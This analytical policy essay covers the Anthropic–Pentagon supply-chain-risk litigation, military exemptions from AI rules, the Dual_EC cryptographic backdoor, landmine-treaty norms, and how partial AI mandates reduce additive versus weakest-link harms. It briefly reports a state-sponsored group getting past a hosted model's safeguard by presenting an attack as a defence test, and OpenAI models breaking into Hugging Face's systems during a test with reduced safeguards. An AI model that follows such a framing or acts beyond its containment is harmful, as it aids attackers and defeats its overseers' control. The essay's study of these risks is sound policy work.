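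Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

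### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth relied on two laws that let him exclude a supplier over "supply chain risk". The laws define the term differently. Congress lets only the federal appeals court in Washington hear challenges under one of them, so Anthropic had to sue in two places.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Section 4713, from a 2018 procurement law |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
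| What that person might do | Sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. Congress had passed the law in 2010 because it feared attacks on military networks through foreign suppliers, and the department's 2012 instructions referred to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The government's only written rationale was a four-page memorandum by Michael, and nothing in the record explained what milder measures officials had considered. Lin also ruled against the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which went far beyond what section 3252 allows.

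The D.C. Circuit's appeals ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), concerned only the exclusion under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that Anthropic encodes restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, a technology trade body that supported Anthropic in court, explains how the majority concluded that this posed a supply chain risk. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. On that reading, a company that trains a model to refuse can be manipulating it to deny its function, whatever the company's motives.

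Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the neighbouring words in the statute, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", limited it to deliberate subversion by deceptive means. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

The majority's reading seems too broad. Every major AI model has trained refusals, so nearly every supplier would meet the definition, including those that accepted the Pentagon's terms. Suppliers would be protected mainly by the secretary's duty to find in writing that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. In this case, the majority accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break without first examining each use of Claude by each contractor.

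The two rulings are compatible on the statutes. Bot Mutiny quotes the appeals court as having "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the rulings conflict over free speech. Lin found that the government punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, while the appeals court found that it acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term.

Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning, which depends on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon hired it anyway. Officials kept negotiating even after Amodei published an essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. They acted only when the talks broke down. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same history, because the two limits had been in place for two years without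 anyone calling them a security risk. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk grew when Anthropic behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The order of events shows that advocacy alone did not provoke the designation. The effect of the refusal is hard to separate from that of the criticism, because Amodei delivered both in the same public statement, and Michael's memorandum lists both the contract terms and the publicity as causes of the risk. The courts also put the burden of proof on different sides. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted without that speech, whereas the appeals court required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. Lin was also judging the president's ban and the order to contractors, which look much more like punishment than purchasing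 decisions.

After both rulings, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. Lin's order removed the broader bans, so those contractors can use Claude for their other customers.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition it argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would rehear the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, but the split panel and the conflict with Lin's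 ruling make his more plausible.

A rehearing would not by itself end Claude's exclusion. Clearinghouse's court-case database entry, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, records that in April the judges declined to suspend the exclusion. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during an active conflict.

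### Who should decide what the model may do?

A commander needs to know in advance what a system will do. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make an important operation fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Michael also told Lin's court that in December 2025 Anthropic had said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer facing a missile attack cannot wait for a company's approval.

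The Pentagon had much less evidence that Anthropic could make a working model fail. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company cannot reach, alter or shut down Claude once it is on military systems. A deployed model does not change on its own, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

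The appeals court answered that the Pentagon cannot keep using the same model for ever, and that Anthropic decides how to train the next one. This is a fair point, because tests can miss a refusal that appears only in unusual circumstances. But it applies to every supplier, since a company that signs an "any lawful use" term can still deliver a model with a refusal that nobody discovers until a crisis.

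The best-documented refusal came in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using the standard commercial version of Claude and it rejected some of the agency's prompts. This had nothing to do with the two disputed limits. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to get it suitable access, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. Trained refusals are more likely to interrupt government work than a clause in a contract, and deleting the clause does not remove them. The D.C. Circuit notes, for example, that Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Claude could keep refusing such requests under an "any lawful use" contract unless someone retrained it.

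Hegseth's other argument was that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president. If each supplier wrote its own rules, an army's options would depend partly on which companies had won its contracts. Anthropic agreed that military decisions belong to the government, but it wanted to keep its product out of two kinds of decision.

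On surveillance, the company argued that existing law predates what AI makes possible. For instance, an agency may be able to lawfully buy commercial records of people's movements, and a model could combine them with other data to track millions of people at once. That is a better argument for Congress to change the law than for a company to settle the question by contract. But until Congress acts, an "any lawful use" term permits surveillance that legislators didn't foresee and so didn't prohibit.

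Anthropic's main argument about autonomous weapons was that Claude was not reliable enough. A developer is well placed to judge how its own model fails, and warning a military about those failures is not an attempt to make its decisions. The Pentagon could test Claude for itself, though, and might reasonably accept more errors than Anthropic would. For example, a system that shoots down incoming missiles may be worth having even if it sometimes fires at nothing.

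Nobody in the California case disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The dispute was over whether officials could also label Anthropic a threat, which the company feared would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Henderson pointed out that Anthropic's replacement would now face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The ruling therefore makes it more expensive for any supplier to insist on a limit, even one it discloses before signing.

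### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. The passages it published let the department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added a term against intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances.

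OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's was. Anthropic prohibited lethal autonomous warfare whether or not it was legal, while OpenAI's clause prohibits only what other rules already forbid. The clause gives OpenAI grounds to object if the Pentagon breaks those rules, but the Pentagon writes some of them. OpenAI's surveillance term is closer to what Anthropic wanted, although much depends on what counts as intentional.

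OpenAI's technical safeguards may matter more than the wording of its contract, because they give it some chance of noticing misuse, which Anthropic did not have with Claude Gov. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". He was describing a competitor on the day Anthropic lost the customer, but outsiders cannot easily prove him wrong while most of the contract remains private.

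Press reports in February 2026 said that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted the Pentagon's lawful-use standard for classified work. The reports mentioned no limits like OpenAI's. In April, Google reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful government purpose. The reported wording states that the models are not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, which reads more like advice than a prohibition. It also gives Google no right to veto a lawful decision.

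Employees did not always share their companies' position. Staff at OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit.

### The armed forces' own rules

A military that is exempt from civilian AI law, and whose suppliers have waived their limits, still has internal rules. The main American rule for autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. It requires these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

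The directive puts more weight on testing and review. Senior Pentagon officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before full development begins and again before troops receive them. If this process works, it should catch the problem Anthropic worried about, because an unreliable model ought to fail its tests. But everyone who checks compliance works for the department that wants the weapon, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. The directive also doesn't cover mass surveillance, which falls under separate intelligence and privacy law.

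Britain's JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, is broader. It covers AI throughout defence, from office software to weapons, and requires teams to manage a system's ethical and safety risks from design to retirement. Each major part of the ministry appoints a senior officer to oversee responsible use. As in the United States, these checks are internal, so the public mostly has to trust that officials carry them out.

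Congress could turn some of the American policy into law through the defence authorisation bill for 2027, which sets military policy for the year. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June 2026, with autonomous weapons provisions that came largely from a Democratic bill and that the Republican majority accepted. The draft would turn the directive's review process into a statute, which a defence secretary could not rewrite alone. It would also spell out what human judgement requires:

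- operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down
- the system must give them adequate monitoring data and a fail-safe way to take manual control
- it must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets

The draft would prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI, so it is not an attempt to keep autonomous weapons out of the armed forces. Committee provisions like these can change or disappear before Congress passes a final bill.

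The committee's draft deals mainly with the weapons limit, one of Anthropic's two. It would regulate these weapons, whereas Anthropic had refused to take part. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in Democratic senators' other bills. Anthropic's refusal therefore covered uses that neither the directive nor the draft would clearly prevent.

The draft does improve on the directive's methods for checking compliance. It would create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for establishing whether autonomous systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. That office is still part of the department, but it tests weapons and doesn't buy them. In the same year, the Pentagon's budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds.

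## Do exemptions for the state weaken the rules for everyone else?

Exemptions for the state have weakened civilian protection in a few documented cases, but in fewer ways than critics usually suggest. Surveillance methods have spread from the military and intelligence agencies to the police, and a security standard that an American intelligence agency helped to write left ordinary companies open to intruders. There is much less evidence that AI companies loosen the rules that apply to the public in order to win military customers, or that people ignore a rule because the government is exempt. An exemption can also be necessary to get a rule adopted at all.

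### Military tools in police hands

Palantir took early funding from the CIA's investment arm and built programs that help intelligence analysts connect people, phone numbers and places. In 2017 police in the German state of Hesse began using a version of this software. No AI law applied, so the limits came from the constitution. In February 2023 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the Hesse law permitting the analysis and a similar law in Hamburg let the police search too many people's data for too little reason. Hesse then rewrote its law and continued to use the software.

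Baltimore police hired a company whose planes photographed most of the city about once a second, so that officers could trace people's movements to and from a crime. The company's founder had developed the method for the US Air Force to track people who planted bombs in Iraq. The police tried it secretly in 2016 and publicly in 2020. In June 2021, months after the 2020 flights had ended, a federal appeals court held that they violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

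Ordinary courts limited both systems, but only after the police had used them. Neither case shows that a military exemption in an AI law caused the problem, because neither place had such a law. Today the EU's AI Act would cover a police force as soon as it used a military system for police work. Ajanovic, of the digital rights group EDRi, told Besliu that a check at that point is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developer collected the data and trained the model. He is probably right about secret training data, though an inspector could still measure how often the finished system misidentifies people.

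Besliu's own examples of face recognition mostly involve commercial products. Clearview AI, which sells to police forces, reportedly works closely with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, used software from the company Corsight alongside Google Photos to help identify potential targets. Two contractors on EU-funded military AI projects could move technology from military to civilian use. Spain's Indra is aiming its IndraMind product at civil infrastructure as well as defence, and Germany's Hensoldt makes computers that can connect military sensors to civilian aircraft. Hensoldt says nobody has deployed this equipment for civilian purposes.

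AI probably moves from civilian to military use more often than the reverse. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that commercial models carry personal data into military use. Companies train the models on information about ordinary people, and armed forces then adapt them for surveillance and for choosing targets. Someone's data can therefore end up in an exempt system even if no military product ever enters civilian life. However, much of the paper's evidence about general-purpose models consists of proposals and contractors' advertising. The paper acknowledges that the Israeli targeting systems it discusses, such as Lavender, were not general-purpose models.

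Military purchasing can also spread civilian standards. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, notes that AI with both civilian and military uses is among the largest categories that armed forces buy. An army that buys a product built to civilian rules also gets its safeguards, unless it has them removed. Romansky wants the EU to bring its civilian and military rules closer together, and cites border control as an area where the two already overlap.

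### A standard with a suspected back door

The best-documented case of a government agency compromising a shared standard comes from cryptography. Encryption programs need random numbers to make keys. A computer usually gets them from a generator, which turns a short secret number, called its internal state, into a long stream of numbers that looks random. Anyone who learns the internal state can predict the rest of the stream, and therefore the keys made from it.

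In 2006 NIST approved four random number generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual_EC), which the NSA had designed. Dual_EC uses two public points on a curve, P and Q. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. At each step the generator multiplies Q by its state, *s*, and releases most of one coordinate of the result as its output. It multiplies P by the same *s* to get its next state.

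This is safe as long as nobody knows how P and Q are related. Suppose that whoever chose them made P equal to *d* times Q, and kept *d*. That person can reconstruct the point *s*Q from the output and multiply it by *d*. The result is *s*P, because *d* × *s*Q equals *s* × *d*Q, and *s*P gives the generator's next state. The output leaves out 16 bits of the coordinate, so the attacker has to try 65,536 possibilities, which an ordinary computer can do easily.

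Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described the problem at a conference in 2007. They could not tell whether anyone had *d*, and NIST kept recommending the generator for six more years. In September 2013, the *New York Times* published an article, based on documents from former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, which strongly implied that the agency had designed the weakness deliberately. NIST immediately advised people to stop using Dual_EC. RSA Security, which sold encryption software to other companies, gave similar advice less than two weeks later. Threatpost describes the generator as the core of a secret $10 million contract between RSA and the NSA. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

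Nobody has publicly produced the value of *d* for the points in the standard, so the NSA's back door remains an inference, though a strong one. A different *d* caused much more visible damage at Juniper Networks, an American company whose equipment protects virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted connections between a company's offices. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) reconstructed what happened by taking apart dozens of versions of Juniper's software.

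Juniper added Dual_EC in 2008 and seemed to take two precautions. It used its own Q instead of the one in NIST's standard, and it meant to pass the output through a second generator that would hide the pattern. The second precaution never worked, because two parts of the program shared a counter. Reseeding the second generator set the counter to its final value, so the generator's loop never ran and the program sent out the raw Dual_EC numbers.

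The same Juniper release also made the attack easier by lengthening a random number from 20 bytes to 32. Each device sends the other such a number when they start a VPN connection, and anyone watching can read it. An eavesdropper needs about 26 bytes to recover the generator's state, so the old length would have prevented the attack. Checkoway and colleagues knew of no security benefit from going above 20 bytes.

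In 2012 someone got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q, a constant used by the Dual_EC random number generator, with a different one. Juniper shipped software with the changed Q until December 2015, and the intruders could decrypt that software's traffic if they had kept *d*, the matching secret number. In 2013 Juniper told its customers that its products should not be vulnerable to the problem with Dual_EC. Researchers tested the attack by buying one of the devices, installing a Q of their own and decrypting three kinds of VPN connection from recorded traffic alone.

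Testing the output would not have revealed the change, since the numbers looked just as random with either Q. An accredited laboratory had certified the software for government use without noticing that the second generator never ran. This was a worse failure than Clipper's, because the intruders only had to change a few constants in a design that already allowed a back door. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the Pentagon had tied some of its contracts to the use of Dual_EC, and that the intruders were a group linked to the Chinese government.

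NIST changed the standard and its own procedures. In April, NIST (2014) removed Dual_EC from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence, and told buyers to ask their suppliers whether products relied on it. The final version, described in a NIST (2015) bulletin, also leaves it out. The agency published a draft of its process for writing cryptographic standards for public comment, and asked its main advisory committee to review the process. The committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice for itself and reject it when necessary.

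Dual_EC is evidence about who writes a standard more than about who is exempt from one. The NSA had a trusted role in drafting a standard that other people would rely on, while part of its job was to read those people's messages. The federal government used Juniper's products too, and that did not keep the weakness out, so making spy agencies live under a standard may not lead them to protect it. No comparable case has come to light in AI. The nearest risk would be an intelligence agency that helped to write the tests for dangerous models while wanting some of those models to pass.

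### What AI companies changed

Several large AI companies loosened their limits on military work in 2024 and 2025.

| Date | Company | Earlier position | New position |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Banned "military and warfare" uses and weapons development | Bans developing or using weapons, but no longer all military uses |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | One general usage policy | Exceptions for selected government agencies |
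| November 2024 | Meta | Banned military and espionage uses of its Llama models | Same ban, with an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors |
| February 2025 | Google | Pledged not to build weapons or certain surveillance tools | Pledge removed; general commitment to international law and human rights |

The companies were fairly open about wanting government work. OpenAI said that some national security uses fitted its mission and mentioned a cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Google argued in its announcement that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments support national security. In the summer of 2025, each company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The timing fits the theory that suppliers relax their policies to attract state customers, although each company could also see its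 competitors relaxing theirs.

These changes mainly affected what governments could do and gave ordinary users almost no new permissions. OpenAI still banned everyone from developing or using weapons with its models. Meta's ban still applied to the public, and Anthropic's exceptions covered only the agencies it had chosen. Google's pledge had limited what Google itself would build, while a separate policy governed its customers.

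Google's change comes closest to a general weakening of the rules. Its 2018 principles, which followed a staff protest over a Pentagon project, had ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms" for any customer. Removing that line gave Google more freedom in dealing with foreign police forces and private buyers as well as the American military. The change does not show that Google has used this freedom.

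A supplier can also keep civilian safeguards in place by making a separate model for the state, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. This costs money, so a smaller company might prefer to sell everybody one version with looser limits. After the appeals court's ruling against Anthropic, some companies may decide not to publish firm limits. That would weaken the rules for civilians, but the policy changes so far don't show that this is happening.

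### Do people disobey a rule-maker who is exempt?

Research on legitimacy gives some reason to expect that exempting the state weakens the rules for everyone else. In a 2011 experiment by Baldassarri and Grossman, 1,543 farmers from 50 Ugandan cooperatives played a game in which they could keep money or contribute it to a common fund. A monitor could punish players who gave too little. The farmers contributed more under monitors they had elected than under monitors chosen by lottery. This suggests that people's view of an authority can affect how well they cooperate, but the experiment did not exempt anyone from a rule.

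A closer case is the British scandal of May 2020, when newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had driven across England during the national lockdown. *The Cummings Effect* (2020), by Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, examined 220,755 survey responses from 40,597 people. Confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic fell quickly in England after the news broke, while people in Scotland and Wales did not lose confidence in their own governments in the same way. The effect on behaviour is harder to isolate, because the government was relaxing the lockdown in the same weeks.

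*The Power of Example* (Ajzenman, 2021) found that secondary school students in Mexico cheated more on tests after the public learned that local officials had been corrupt. The effect lasted for more than a year.

A military exemption differs from the Cummings and Mexican cases because a legislature debates it and writes it into law, whereas Cummings appeared to break a rule that applied to him and the Mexican officials were corrupt. Hardly anyone drives faster because ambulances may ignore the speed limit, since the reason for that exemption is obvious. People might see an exemption for missile defence the same way, but not one for spying on protesters. Opponents of the EU's message-scanning plan argued that its exemption for state accounts showed ministers did not trust their own technology. It is impossible to tell how much that argument contributed to the failure of compulsory scanning.

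AI laws also mostly bind companies, which have lawyers and can be fined, so a sense of unfairness may matter less to them than to individuals. Nobody seems to have tested whether developers or users comply less with an AI rule when the state exempts itself. Of the four ways an exemption might do harm, this one has the least evidence.

### Exemptions as the price of a rule

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a far more blatant exemption than any AI law. It lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons while every other member promises not to acquire them. The five would hardly have joined without it. About 190 countries belong to the treaty, and by the end of 2025 only North Korea had announced that it was leaving.

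The other members do resent the arrangement. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, and none of the nuclear powers has joined it. But those countries did not respond by building their own weapons. They had reasons to stay in the older treaty, including help with civilian nuclear power, inspections of their neighbours and a promise from the five to negotiate disarmament. An AI law that exempts the state offers civilian companies no comparable benefits in return.

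The EU's AI Act probably would not have passed without a military exemption, although the exemption could have been narrower. But exempting the state does not guarantee that a proposal will pass, as the scanning plan showed.

### Landmines and the countries that never joined

The negotiators of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, by contrast, refused to exempt anyone. The treaty bans antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them. The United States wanted an exception for the defence of South Korea, and CNA's *The Work of the Mine Ban Treaty Is Unfinished* (2024) gives this as the main reason it never joined. China, Russia, India and Pakistan also stayed out. In 2025 the treaty had 166 members, and 31 countries remained outside.

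Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* that the treaty changed how these countries behaved even though they had not joined, because it created a standard that even powerful governments had to take into account. The American record up to early 2024 supports his argument. According to CNA, the United States had not used antipersonnel mines since 1991, apart from one incident in Afghanistan, and had not made or transferred any since 1997.

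Some of that restraint came before the treaty, however. The United States suspended its exports in October 1992, five years before anyone signed, so the treaty cannot have caused that decision. It may have made the decision harder to reverse, but reversal was still not very hard. The Trump administration loosened American policy in 2020. The Biden administration tightened it again in 2022 and promised not to transfer mines, but in November and December 2024 it announced two transfers of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine.

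The pattern is similar at the United Nations General Assembly, which votes every year on a resolution supporting the treaty. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), 142 countries voted for it in 1997 and 173 in 2024. A core of 13 non-members, including the United States, Russia, India and Pakistan, had consistently abstained, but in 2024 Russia voted against. Countries can also vote in favour without accepting the ban themselves. Singapore supports the resolution while insisting on its right to acquire landmines for self-defence. E-International Relations' *Norms Without the Great Powers*, a review of Bower's book, notes that he does not claim a universal effect, since some outsiders use other legal frameworks to avoid the ban.

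The effect on production and trade looks stronger. Human Rights Watch (2024) credits the treaty with reducing production of antipersonnel mines and virtually ending transfers. By 2025 the campaign listed 12 countries that still made such mines or reserved the right to, and only four of them (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) seemed to be actively producing or developing them. A ban on this scale leaves manufacturers with few lawful customers, so it can affect companies even in countries that never signed.

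The Mine Ban Treaty did not restrain the countries that most wanted to use antipersonnel mines. Russia has laid at least 13 types in Ukraine since 2022, and Myanmar's army has used mines every year since the International Campaign to Ban Landmines began reporting in 1999. Factory-made antipersonnel mines killed or injured 1,540 people in 2024, three times as many as in 2020.

Total casualties are a less reliable guide. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links new use, production and acquisition to the deaths and injuries of at least 6,929 people in 2025, up from 6,279 in 2024. These totals include victims of old mines and other unexploded weapons. The Associated Press's *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that Syria had 1,602 casualties in 2025, largely because civilians were returning home after the fall of the Assad government. Syria had 1,015 casualties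 in 2024, so its increase accounts for about nine-tenths of the worldwide increase. Myanmar's total fell slightly, from 2,029 to 1,891.

The treaty has also begun to lose members. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland were due to follow in January and February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. In July 2025 Ukraine declared it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not allow members to suspend it or to withdraw during a war.

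All five departing countries border Russia and cited its invasion of Ukraine as their reason for leaving. Their armed forces had been less convinced that they needed mines. Latvia's commander said in January 2024 that far more efficient modern weapons were available, and Estonia's said in December 2024 that the country could achieve its military aims without leaving the treaty. The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states nevertheless recommended withdrawal in March 2025, saying this would give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland, Lithuania and Poland have indicated they will start producing mines.

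So a powerful country outside a rule can weaken the commitment of those inside it, even after a quarter of a century. Here it did so mainly through fear, as the ministers cited the military threat and did not complain that Russia's absence made the ban unfair. Banks and hospitals are not in a similar position when an AI law exempts their own country's army, because the army is not their rival. The withdrawals are therefore better evidence of how armies will treat limits on military AI than of whether civilians will follow the limits that apply to them.

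## How much protection remains when rivals refuse?

A rival's refusal to adopt safeguards matters much less for some harms than for others. If most of the AI systems fraudsters use won't help them, there will be less fraud even if a few countries ignore the rule. But if one unprotected system is enough to help someone start an epidemic, those few countries may leave everyone in danger.

### Harm that adds up

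Fraud is an additive harm, meaning it grows with the number of unprotected systems. Three shares determine how much a partial mandate reduces it. Coverage is the share of harmful use that happens on systems under the mandate. Effectiveness is the share of that use the safeguard prevents. Displacement is the share of harmful users who move to systems outside the mandate.

reduction in harm = coverage × effectiveness × (1 − displacement)

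If a safeguard covers 80 per cent of harmful use and prevents 90 per cent of the harm from that use, total harm falls by 72 per cent as long as nobody switches to a system without the safeguard. If three quarters of the harmful users it covers switch, harm falls by only 18 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured how many users switch to avoid a real AI safeguard.

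The formula assumes that people who move do as much harm as before. If they do only half as much because the alternative is worse, the reduction in harm in the second case is 48 per cent instead of 18. The formula also assumes that all harmful users do equal harm. If the three quarters who move had been doing nine tenths of the harm, the reduction is about 7 per cent.

Attackers who switched to a downloadable model in the summer of 2026 would have lost a good deal of ability. Woodward and Rogoyski describe British and American government tests comparing Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, with the best hosted models. The testers gave each model 41 recent flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The best hosted models used about twenty of them to run code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, while Kimi K3 could not do this with any. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3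 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest hosted models completed it six or seven times.

The testers had switched off the hosted models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from those models than the testers did. Downloadable models also improve quickly, so an attacker who waits a few months before switching to one gives up less capability.

Some capable attackers still use hosted models. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent against about thirty organisations. The group initially got past the safeguard by presenting the attack as a test of defences, and the model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Anthropic had a chance to notice the attack because the group used a hosted model.

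### Harm that one actor can cause

The idea of a weakest link in collective protection comes from the economist Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). He pointed out that a community's protection can be the sum of what its members contribute, but sometimes it equals the smallest contribution, as with a flood wall that is only as good as its lowest stretch. In other cases it equals the largest, as when one laboratory finds a vaccine that everybody can use.

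Under a strict weakest-link rule, one country's refusal would make everyone else's safeguards worthless. AI is probably less extreme, because an unprotected developer would not necessarily cause a disaster. Suppose 25 developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing one. The chance that all of them avoid it is 0.9²⁵, or about 7 per cent, so the chance of a disaster is about 93 per cent. If a mandate removes the risk from 20 of them, the chance of a disaster falls to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

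These numbers are illustrative too, and changing the assumptions changes the result a lot:

| Assumption | No mandate | Mandate covers 20 of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer has a 10% risk | 93% | 41% |
| Each has a 1% risk | 22% | 5% |
| The five holdouts have a 30% risk, the others 10% | 98% | 83% |
| Each has a 10% risk, but all fail together or not at all | 10% | 10% |

When each developer's risk is small, covering four fifths of them removes nearly four fifths of the danger, much as it would for fraud. The result is worst when the most reckless developers refuse, which seems fairly likely. The last row describes a flaw that all the developers share, such as a training method that fails the same way everywhere. Fixing it at 20 developers would not help if the other five could still cause the same disaster.

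If each developer has a 10 per cent risk of causing a disaster each year, the five holdouts will bring the total chance back to 93 per cent after five years. A partial mandate would then mainly delay a disaster, as export controls delayed the spread of encryption. Governments could also lower the holdouts' risk without their agreement by publishing methods that make AI safer. If those methods halved each holdout's risk to 5 per cent, the chance of a disaster in the first year would fall from 41 to 23 per cent.

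Hirshleifer thought people were less likely to shirk under a weakest-link rule, because shirking lowers their own protection too. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, with players who took turns to contribute. As the theory predicts, free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the rule where only the largest contribution counts. This is mildly encouraging for an AI treaty, but a government has the same reason to contribute only if it expects the others to do their part and fears the disaster more than it wants to be ahead.

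### Which harms are which

The harm from fraud adds up because each scam has its own victims. Professional gangs will probably move to unprotected models, but many casual fraudsters will use whatever is on their phones.

Cyberattacks are mostly additive as well. The increase that Britain's cyber agency reported in late 2026 consisted of familiar attacks happening faster and more often, so any rule that makes some of them harder is useful. Self-spreading programs are the main exception. In 2017 Russian military intelligence released one called NotPetya in Ukraine, and it spread to companies around the world, causing about $10 billion in damage by an American government estimate. A single attacker caused that damage, and it was part of an armed force, which most AI laws would exempt.

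Biological misuse is the clearest weakest-link harm if the pathogen spreads from person to person. The harm from a poison or a germ that doesn't spread is closer to additive, since each attack affects only the people it reaches. Even for a contagious disease, the attacker needs laboratory skill and materials as well as a helpful model, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can check their orders. If those barriers keep each potential attacker's chance of success very low, partial coverage does more good than one would expect for a weakest-link harm. But it does very little against the rare person who has the skill and is willing to look for an unprotected model.

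Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer can't stop it, is harder to classify. The known incidents have been limited. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the damage was local and people could investigate and repair it. Ten such incidents would be roughly ten times as bad as one. But a much more capable system might copy itself widely or do something irreversible, and then one developer's failure would affect everyone. Because nobody can rule that out, I would treat loss of control as a weakest-link harm for the most capable systems and as an additive harm for the rest.

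Mandates on what customers can do with a model would not have covered the Hugging Face case. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for a test and believed the test environment was isolated. They see this mainly as a failure of containment, which a law could address only by regulating what developers do before release.

### The race argument

Opponents of regulation often argue that a country that restrains its AI companies will lose to one that doesn't. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) names the Trump administration as one of the critics who cite this danger.

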